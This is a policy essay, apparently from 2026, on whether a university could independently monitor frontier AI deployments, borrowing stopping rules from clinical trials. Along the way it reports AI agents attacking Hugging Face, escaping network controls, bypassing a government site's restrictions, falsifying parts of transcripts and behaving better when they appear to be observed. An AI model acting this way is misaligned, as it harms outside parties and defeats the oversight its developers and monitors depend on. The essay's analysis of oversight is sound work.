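American companies will soon be legally required to accept outside assessment, but only under state law. From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which is too infrequent to count as monitoring. A company that dismissed its auditor in 2027 would break its promise under the accord but would not violate the Illinois audit rule.

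A draft federal bill includes provisions on verification, but its prospects looked poor in September, when Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Lawsuits have begun, including a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but they usually come after the damage, which an assessor might prevent.

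The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators for models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. They can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to such models after release. A university group could apply for that access, which would let it use the model but not see records of how the public uses it.

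### Government institutes, non-profits and accountants

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models for three years. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It wants to help developers work out better practices, not to impose requirements on them, so its role is closer to that of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC) than to that of a drug regulator.

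The US government has focused on the period before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to new models 30 days early. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating the models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. In a letter of 9 September, released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. A confidential process might still catch a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot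 judge how strict it is.

Non-profits do some of the most technical work. METR, for example, evaluates what frontier models can do and how well companies keep them under control. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, wrote that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. It added that assessors could use inconsistent research designs because the field had no technical standards.

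*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification that can withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. A university-based monitor would need to work towards the higher levels.

Accountants also see a market here. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountancy body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter, which is at least as often as many DMCs meet.

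### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify whether a slowdown was real. In this arrangement, called embedded assessment, evaluators have much the same access as employees.

Six days later Anthropic announced that it would do this with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will involve testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million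 a year, roughly what Duke's institute earned from all its clients in 2015. A university trying to hire the same specialists would struggle to match that spending.

The evaluators are to watch models during training, follow deployment decisions and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will inform the work. That experience is an advantage over most university departments, which have never installed AI systems for businesses.

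The same experience creates a conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the model it will evaluate. A report that made Claude look unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales, whatever the terms of the evaluation contract. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a person with a financial tie of that size to the sponsor should not sit on a DMC.

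More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out stricter terms on the day of the Accenture announcement, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full control over what they write, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the AI company. Accenture does not appear to meet the last condition.

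Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The company says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In medicine, the sponsor also pays the data monitoring committee, but the fees for a few meetings a year are small compared with a billion-dollar programme. A consulting firm that has built a department around one client has much more to lose by annoying that client than a committee member does.

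The forum's signatories also want each company to admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements. A university group could be one of them, which would be far easier than replacing a firm of Accenture's size.

### Where the universities are

Academics influence frontier AI mostly as individuals. The most prominent is probably Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has given this board committee the authority to delay a model's release until the company has addressed safety concerns. It resembles the board committees that the accord asks every signatory to have. In a drug trial, its nearest counterpart would be a group of the sponsor's own directors, who decide how to act on the DMC's advice. Kolter holds the seat personally, so if he left, Carnegie Mellon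 would keep neither the authority nor the information that came with it.

Other academics assess AI companies through private work or separate organisations. Krywko interviewed three of them for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, directs a consultancy. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory. Universities may be an awkward base for this work, but three people are too few to show that.

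Chiodo thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody could check some specialists' work. If he is right, a single university department would struggle, since it might have excellent statisticians but nobody who has run a large training job.

Academics can also study models without a company's cooperation, but an evaluator may see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Steinhardt's team at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning.

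Chiodo concludes that auditors also need to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary conversations don't help anyone anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep testing models before release, but a weaker argument against monitoring, since a DMC can't foresee side effects either and is useful because it notices them early.

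University policy centres work mainly from published material. For example, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, analyses public evidence of how companies have responded to outside evaluations. Researchers can compare companies' announcements this way, but they would miss a warning that a company received in private and ignored.

None of these academics or centres is a university body with standing access to deployment data, meaning a continuing right to examine how a model behaves in real use. A company may have granted a university such access without publicising it, but the best-known arrangements of 2026 are with consultants, non-profits and governments.

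The accord does not define an independent assessor, so a company could appoint a university, but that is unlikely in the first round. A university would have to agree terms on data, security and publication before 31 December, and then find staff who could start at once. Consulting and accountancy firms already have contracts and teams for this kind of work, and they are used to starting quickly.

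## What data would the monitor need, and could a university be trusted with it?

A university that won a contract to assess an AI company would start with almost no data, because the company holds most of the records of what its products do. The university would have to know which records to request, and the company would have to trust it to keep them safe.

### What to ask for

Suppose a chatbot's safety filter, a program that scans conversations for dangerous content, flags 2,000 conversations one week and 4,000 the next. Dangerous use may have doubled, the chatbot may have gained users, or the company may have released a new model or made the filter more sensitive.

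To tell whether a rise in flagged conversations from one week to the next reflects more dangerous use, the monitor needs the total number of conversations in each week and a dated list of changes to the model and the filter that flags them. If the filter changed, the company can run the old version on the second week's conversations. If the old version flags about 2,000, as it did in the first week, dangerous use probably hasn't grown much.

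A filter also misses some dangerous conversations, so the monitor needs a random sample of the conversations the filter did not flag. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 30,000 of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations are dangerous. For a chatbot with ten million conversations a week, that still allows for up to about 1,000 missed cases a week.

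Conversations don't show what happened afterwards. If a man follows a chatbot's medical advice and ends up in hospital, the conversation may end with him thanking it, and the monitor would learn of the harm only from an incident report. Customer data also leave out the company's internal agents, which are models that carry out tasks on its computers with little supervision.

| Data | Who holds it | Why it is sensitive | Most practical way to share it |
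|---|---|---|---|
| Usage totals and random samples | Developer, cloud hosts, businesses that build on the model | Users' private lives and customers' business secrets | Summaries, or queries that the company runs |
| Safety-filter hits | Developer, sometimes business customers | People in crisis or under suspicion; clues to how the filter works | Weekly counts, with single cases in a secure room |
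| Incident reports | Users, business customers, public services, developer | Lawsuits and reputation | Copies without names, by a fixed deadline |
| Changes to models and safeguards | Developer | Plans and methods that rivals could copy | A dated log, with notice of major changes |
| Internal agents' activity | Developer | Source code, training methods, security weaknesses | Employee-like access at the company's offices |

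No single company has all the information a monitor would need. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that cloud hosts, application providers, users and the people affected each know different things. A tutoring company that builds on someone else's model may know that its pupils are twelve years old, while the developer sees only their questions. A rejected job applicant may not know that the recruiter acted on a model's advice.

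For agents that companies use internally, the useful data is mostly about how much freedom the agents have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies disclose how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under this proposal, companies would publish summaries and show the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, because the details could help rivals, or help attackers and misbehaving models avoid the safeguards.

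### Why the secrecy is different from a trial's

Clinical trials keep interim results secret mainly so that people don't act on them too early, and most of that secrecy can end when the trial does. The sponsor also needs its data monitoring committee (DMC) to look at results that the sponsor itself shouldn't see.

AI companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as users' privacy, trade secrets and the security of their systems, and these don't expire on a known date. A company has also already seen the data, so it gains only the monitor's opinion by sharing it, and it takes a risk with each record it shares.

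Users' privacy would be hard to protect. Patients in clinical trials sign a consent form that explains who may see their records, but few chatbot users expect a university to read their conversations. Removing names may not be enough. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of how chatbots expose users' data, cites research that found language models can infer sensitive facts about people from innocuous text. A neighbour might also recognise someone from a conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a custody hearing.

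The trial's reason for secrecy does apply to the monitor's own methods. A company that knew which conversations the monitor would sample could take more care with those, and a model might learn to recognise the monitor's tests if descriptions of them reached its training data. The monitor would therefore have to keep some details of its methods from the company, at least for a while.

### Seeing the data without taking it away

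One option is to let software read the conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and discards groups too small to hide an individual. This works well for common uses, but a rare danger might appear in only a few conversations and so be discarded with the small groups.

The monitor could instead write a query and have the company run it. Stein and Dunlop mention software that lets researchers analyse data on a company's servers without seeing the records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also suggests secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as ways to give evaluators deeper access to models. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that protects data even while a program is using them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show it did a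 calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Neither tool can show that the company included all the relevant records.

Secure rooms have a longer history. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable office and can read the bank's systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts examine a rival's source code on secured computers and take no copies away, and each visit is logged. Both examples come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI on how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies.

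Its main proposal is employee-like access, which Anthropic has promised Accenture. Evaluators would use the company's systems, question its staff and read its documents, so they could compare what a policy requires with what the staff describe and what the system does. The company could refuse a request only by giving a specific reason. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, because internal systems change too quickly for a report to stay accurate for long.

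Having evaluators work in the company's building can be safer for the company, since it doesn't have to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. But the evaluators will overhear things unrelated to their work. Employees may also censor themselves or move awkward discussions to a channel the evaluators can't see.

The GovAI paper describes a method that would suit the sample of 30,000 customer conversations. Models grade a large number of transcripts, and people read only a small selection. This keeps human readers out of most users' conversations and makes the work affordable, but somebody would need to check how often the grading models are wrong.

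### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one employee of METR, the non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several weaknesses that nobody had previously identified. But the assessment covered only part of the monitoring, and METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached the right people in time. There was only a tentative plan for another visit.

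*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the second assessment, which followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete.

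OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could ask for more data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems.

The terms were also narrow. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important.

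The extra visits made the evidence much better. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it received 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any monitor that depends on a company to select its data could use the same check if it has a second record to compare with.

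Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free credits. The same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out, and they found that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Some of the records were also unreliable, because the agents under study had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

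A monitor could use another company's model for the analysis, but that would send one developer's secrets to a rival's system. The monitor could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on secure computers. That model might be less capable, and the university would need money for the computing.

In October, METR reported on a third exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The three exercises used teams of one to three people, which a university could match if it could find people as skilled. But all three concerned agents inside the companies, so they provide little evidence of whether a company would let outsiders examine its customers' conversations.

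### What academics learned from Facebook

Social media companies also hold data that outsiders need, and academics have spent years trying to get it. In 2018 two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, set up Social Science One to give researchers data from Facebook. Charitable foundations paid for the research so that Facebook would not control the money. Researchers did not get the full version of the main data set, which covered the links people shared, until 2020, after long arguments about privacy.

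The data Facebook gave Social Science One was also faulty. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't identify. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. By then other academics had been using the data for more than a year. Social Science One had solved the problem of who paid, but its researchers still couldn't see how Facebook had put the data together.

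The studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election gave academics more control. The academics took no money from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the main papers, but employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as an outsider. He judged the research rigorous in *Science* in 2023, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later projects. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how its systems worked, so the academics depended on them even to figure out what to ask.

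One of those studies compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. In 2024 a group led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed around the election, which had reduced misinformation in it for part of the study. The comparison may therefore have made the usual feed look better than it normally was. An AI monitor could make the same mistake if it had no dated list of changes to the system it was studying.

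Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory collected data without Facebook's help by having volunteers install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on the site. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. The company said the extension broke its privacy rules and cited a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

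Chatbot users could donate their conversations in a similar way. That would give a university some data the company had not selected, although volunteers are rarely typical users. NYU's reputation did not protect its team, so a monitor would need a contract or a law that stopped the company from closing the monitor's accounts.

### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They can collect what is publicly accessible, or ask a national regulator to approve them as vetted researchers and request internal data. The research must examine systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or assess whether the company is reducing those risks.

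On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by designating it a very large online search engine (European Commission, 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties apply from January 2027, but how much of ChatGPT they cover is less clear. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the search function is plainly included, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. It argues that the chat function could count as a related system, whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators agree, researchers would have a strong case for requesting data on ordinary conversations. If not, the rules might not cover a study of how ChatGPT answers people in distress unless the conversations involved a web search.

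The right has been slow to produce any data. The route to internal data opened in October 2025. By 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The older route to public data has problems too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that can differ from what users see.

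Researchers must also specify exactly what data they want. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), which proposes wider access, warns that outsiders may not know enough about a company's data to do this. Wagner had seen the same difficulty at Meta. Funding can be another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which funders often expect applicants to have the data already, but researchers need money to cover the time and legal help that applying for data takes.

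Article 40 still gives researchers a stronger position than the Ad Observatory had, because a regulator decides who gets access. The Irish regulator, which handles requests to companies based in Ireland, can also end access if researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. One condition is independence from commercial interests, so a monitor that took money from AI companies might not qualify. The law is also designed for research projects, so a monitor that needs new figures every week would have to persuade a regulator to approve a standing request. It probably couldn't use Article 40 to examine internal agents at all.

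### Could a university keep the secrets?

Universities are designed to be open. Visitors come and go, departments often run their own computers, and academics make their careers by publishing. A leak of conversations could expose thousands of people, and a leak of details about a company's security could help criminals or foreign governments.

Much of this risk depends on where the data are. A professor who works in the company's offices on a company laptop is subject to the same controls as a consultant from Accenture. The GovAI paper recommends background checks, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away, all of which can be applied whoever employs the evaluator. Campus security matters for the material that comes back to the university, such as notes, draft reports and emails.

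Public-records laws are a more specific problem. In the United States, anyone can ask a state university for its employees' emails, and the exemptions for trade secrets and unfinished research vary by state. In 2014, Virginia's Supreme Court allowed the University of Virginia to withhold a climate scientist's emails, but only after a dispute of about three years. Private universities are mostly outside these laws, but courts can order them, like any evaluator, to produce documents. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which had to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

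The monitor could avoid some of this by leaving its notes on the company's computers. But the company might then read them, which would harm the monitor's independence more than an occasional records request would. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead, although lawyers would have to check whether the state's law still applied to the notes.

American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it. The exemption that universities usually rely on covers research they are free to publish, so secret work for an AI company might not qualify. Barring all foreign researchers would exclude many of the best people in the field. Checking each person who needs access makes more sense, and most members of the department would never need it.

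Some universities already do secret work by keeping it apart from teaching. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory do classified research for the US government away from the main campus. They have professional staff, controlled buildings and long experience of keeping secrets. Setting up a monitor this way could resolve most of the security objections, but it would lose some of the openness that makes a university attractive as a host. Both laboratories also depend heavily on government contracts.

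The US Census Bureau runs secure rooms with universities, where approved academics work on confidential records. They swear to protect the data for life, and officials check their results before anything leaves the room. A similar room could hold samples of chatbot conversations. The person who checks the results should not work for the AI company, which could otherwise use the privacy check to remove embarrassing findings.

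Staff turnover may be a harder problem than security. Doctoral students and junior researchers usually leave within a few years, often for an AI company, and take what they learned about a competitor with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival, and note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A waiting period could keep a young AI researcher out of most of the best jobs. The university would probably have to pay people during the wait and rely on permanent staff instead of students.

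Students could work with data that would do little damage if it leaked, such as weekly totals and incident reports without names. Conversation samples should be kept in a secure room. Training methods and the records of internal agents can stay at the company, where a few permanent university employees could examine them.

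## What evidence should halt an AI deployment, and who would obey?

A monitor with good data still needs a rule for acting on it. The stopping boundaries used in medical trials don't transfer easily, because they are designed for studies with a comparison group, a planned end and a treatment that stays the same. An AI deployment usually has none of these, although a company could supply some of them.

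### Which parts of a trial's rules stop working

In the invented heart trial, 61 deaths on the pill were alarming because there were only 38 on the placebo. Suppose a monitor finds that a new chatbot model gives real help to a fraudster in 20 of every million sessions (single conversations or tasks). That number alone doesn't show that the new model is worse than the old one, because fraudsters may have been more active that month.

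The simplest way to check whether a new model is causing harm is a staged release. The company gives the new model to a random half of its accounts and keeps the other half on the old model for, say, two weeks. An outside change, such as a new scam, should affect both groups, so a large difference between them probably comes from the model. This comparison can show that the new model is worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off with neither. It also ends when everyone gets the new model, so the company has to wait long enough for the harm to appear.

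Lan and DeMets's spending function needs an expected final total, which a deployment with no end date doesn't have. A monitor that kept testing at the usual 5% level would eventually raise a false alarm about any model, however safe, so the monitor needs a test that can run indefinitely.

Unlike a pill in a clinical trial, an AI system may also change while it is being studied. A company may replace a model or adjust its filters within weeks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined. Taken literally, this would prevent a monitor from ever learning much about a rare harm, because every small update would reset its count to zero. A more workable rule would specify in advance which changes restart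 the count. A new model, or a new tool for an existing one, would restart it, but a minor fix would not.

Finally, many of the people an AI model harms are not its users and, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to the risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A monitor would need a way for banks, hospitals and victims to report harm directly. The company should also have to warn outsiders promptly when its agents have entered their systems.

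### What a clean record can't rule out

Suppose reviewers check 3 million sessions and find no serious events. If the true rate is r per session, the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To get a limit with 95% confidence, the monitor asks what rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3 million sessions, it gives a limit of one serious event per million sessions. A service with a billion sessions a day could therefore have up to 1,000 serious events a day despite the clean record. If the reviewers miss half of all serious events, the limit doubles to 2,000 a day.

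To bring the limit down to one event a day, the monitor would have to review 3 billion sessions, or all the traffic for three days, and find no events. Only software could review that many sessions, and software makes mistakes.

### A test that can run continuously

When some harm is already occurring, the monitor can instead test whether it has become more common. Suppose fraudsters get help in 10 sessions per million in the held-back group, and the monitor wants to know quickly whether the new model has doubled that rate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a suitable test during the Second World War. After each session, the monitor raises the alarm, concludes that the rate is normal, or keeps counting.

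The monitor first chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. Here it accepts a false alarm in 1% of tests when the rate is normal, and a miss in 10% of tests when the rate has doubled. It then keeps a score that measures how much better the higher rate explains the data than the lower one. After x events in n million sessions, the score is

S = x ln(20/10) − (20 − 10)n = 0.693x − 10n

Each event adds 0.693 to the score, and each million sessions subtracts 10. The monitor raises the alarm if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), which is 4.50. It ends the test without an alarm if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), which is −2.29. The table converts these limits into numbers of events.

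| Sessions reviewed | Events expected at the normal rate | End without an alarm | Keep counting | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 500,000 | 5 | 3 or fewer | 4 to 13 | 14 or more |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 11 or fewer | 12 to 20 | 21 or more |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | 25 or fewer | 26 to 35 | 36 or more |

If the rate has doubled, the score rises by an average of 20 × 0.693 − 10 = 3.86 per million sessions. The test ends at 4.50 in 90% of cases and at −2.29 in the other 10%, so the average final score is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82. The monitor therefore needs an average of 3.82 / 3.86 = 0.99 million sessions, or about 1 million. The true figure is slightly higher because the last event usually takes the score past the limit.

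Suppose the monitor relies on a filter that also flags 100 harmless sessions per million, and nobody checks the flags. The monitor then has to distinguish 110 flags per million from 120. Each flag adds only ln(120/110), or 0.0870, to the score. At the higher rate, the score rises by 120 × 0.0870 − 10, or about 0.441, per million sessions. Dividing 3.82 by 0.441 gives about 8.7 million sessions.

A service with a billion sessions a day produces 8.7 million in about 12 minutes, so the company's own software could easily collect that many. A university that received a sample of 100,000 sessions a day would need about three months instead of ten days. It could recover most of the extra time by having people read the flagged sessions, only about 120 per million, and discard the harmless ones. Reading them also guards against a worse mistake, because a rise in false flags from 100 to 110 per million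 would otherwise look exactly like a doubling of real fraud.

When a test ends without an alarm, the monitor starts another. This gives it a second chance to catch a rise it missed, but the false alarms add up. When the rate is normal, a test takes about 725,000 sessions, so a monitor that reviewed 10 million a day would finish about 14 tests daily and raise a false alarm roughly once a week. If it allowed a false alarm in only one test in 10,000, it would raise one about every two years. It would then need about 2 million sessions to detect a real doubling of the rate, which would delay the alarm by less than three hours.

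Mathematics can't show that 10 cases of fraud per million are tolerable and 20 are not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and includes how much risk to accept among the questions it reviews. Kalkar's group does not want evaluators to decide alone which risks call for government intervention. Until lawmakers choose a figure, the company and the monitor would have to agree on one before release, just as a trial's charter sets one in advance. They should also publish it, because the people who might be defrauded have no part in that negotiation.

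### When one event is enough

A monitor would need a list of events so serious that a single occurrence calls for action, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, disabling the software that monitors it, or giving someone usable instructions for a biological weapon.

These triggers should not wait for a disaster. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents caused no harm on that scale when they broke into Hugging Face, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A monitor with a similar threshold would have ignored one of the year's clearest warnings, so a break-in should be a trigger even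 if it does little damage.

OpenAI has adopted this principle for its own inquiries. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company controls its models from training to release. OpenAI promises to investigate any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A single event can also be misleading, because the records may be wrong or someone may have steered the model into doing something it would not have done by itself. The first response should therefore be a temporary restriction while people investigate, much as the Janssen vaccine trial paused after one blood clot and then resumed.

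### Responses short of shutdown

Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. A monitor and a company could likewise agree in advance on a range of responses, so they don't have to devise a response during a crisis. The examples below are illustrative.

| Response | What might prompt it | Cost to users if the alarm is false |
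|---|---|---|
| Pause one session or account | An agent tries a forbidden action | One person waits for a check |
| Tighten a filter or switch off a tool | Fraudsters repeatedly misuse web browsing | Some harmless requests fail |
| Limit an ability to vetted customers | The model gives hackers substantial help | Legitimate researchers have to apply |
| Return to the previous model | Harm doubles with the new model but not in the held-back group | Users lose improvements, and some business software breaks |
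| Withdraw the service | Serious harm continues with the older model | Everyone loses the service |

Companies already use several of these responses. OpenAI offers some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and biology only to vetted experts. Its internal monitoring software can alert staff or pause a research task, depending on the risk. OpenAI also halted internal access to a model that kept probing its surroundings after it met restrictions. The company added new evaluations and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before bringing the model back on a restricted basis, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

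OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible way to decide whether to lift a restriction, but OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards. An outside monitor could choose which situations to replay and judge the severity of what the safeguards missed.

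A complete shutdown is rarely the best first response. On 11 December 2024, a faulty internal change made all of OpenAI's services run badly or stop working for more than four hours. A deliberate sudden halt would affect users in much the same way and could last for days.

In the fraud example, with a billion sessions a day, a doubled rate means 10,000 extra cases of fraud daily. Withdrawing the service would prevent those and the 10,000 that happen anyway, but users would lose a billion sessions a day, or 50,000 for every case prevented. Returning to the old model would prevent the extra 10,000 and leave nearly everyone with a working chatbot. If the events were deaths, the monitor might reasonably prefer a shutdown, but it would still have to consider that some users would switch to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. A patient who stops taking a trial drug, by contrast, normally returns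 to standard care, which doctors understand much better.

The FDA's draft allows weaker evidence for harm than for benefit. That is easier to justify for an unapproved drug than for a chatbot that people already use at work. A monitor could apply this standard to minor, reversible steps, such as switching off one tool for a day, and require stronger evidence for steps that would disrupt users more.

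### How fast could a monitor act?

Companies can stop a model far faster than a committee can meet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, and if it goes down, the models stop too. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), says OpenAI's services for customers run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for taking models down.

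If an AI system handled a billion sessions a day and its fraud rate doubled from one to two cases per 100,000 sessions, there would be 420,000 extra cases during six weeks of checks like those in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

Deciding to halt an AI system is often the slowest part of stopping it, as OpenAI learned on 20 September 2026. A research model found a gap in the company's network controls and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

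A university committee can't respond that quickly, so it should not be the first to act. The company's software could impose the agreed temporary limits automatically. An on-call member of the monitor's permanent staff would review them within hours, and the full committee would meet within days to decide whether to lift, keep or tighten them.

The monitor would gain most from a rule that keeps a restriction in place until the monitor agrees to lift it. The company would then have to persuade the monitor that restarting was safe, whereas a DMC has to persuade a sponsor to stop. After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided for itself when its fixes were good enough. Few companies would give outsiders a complete veto over a product with paying customers. A weaker version would let the company restart over the monitor's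 objection, but only after sending written reasons to its own board.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

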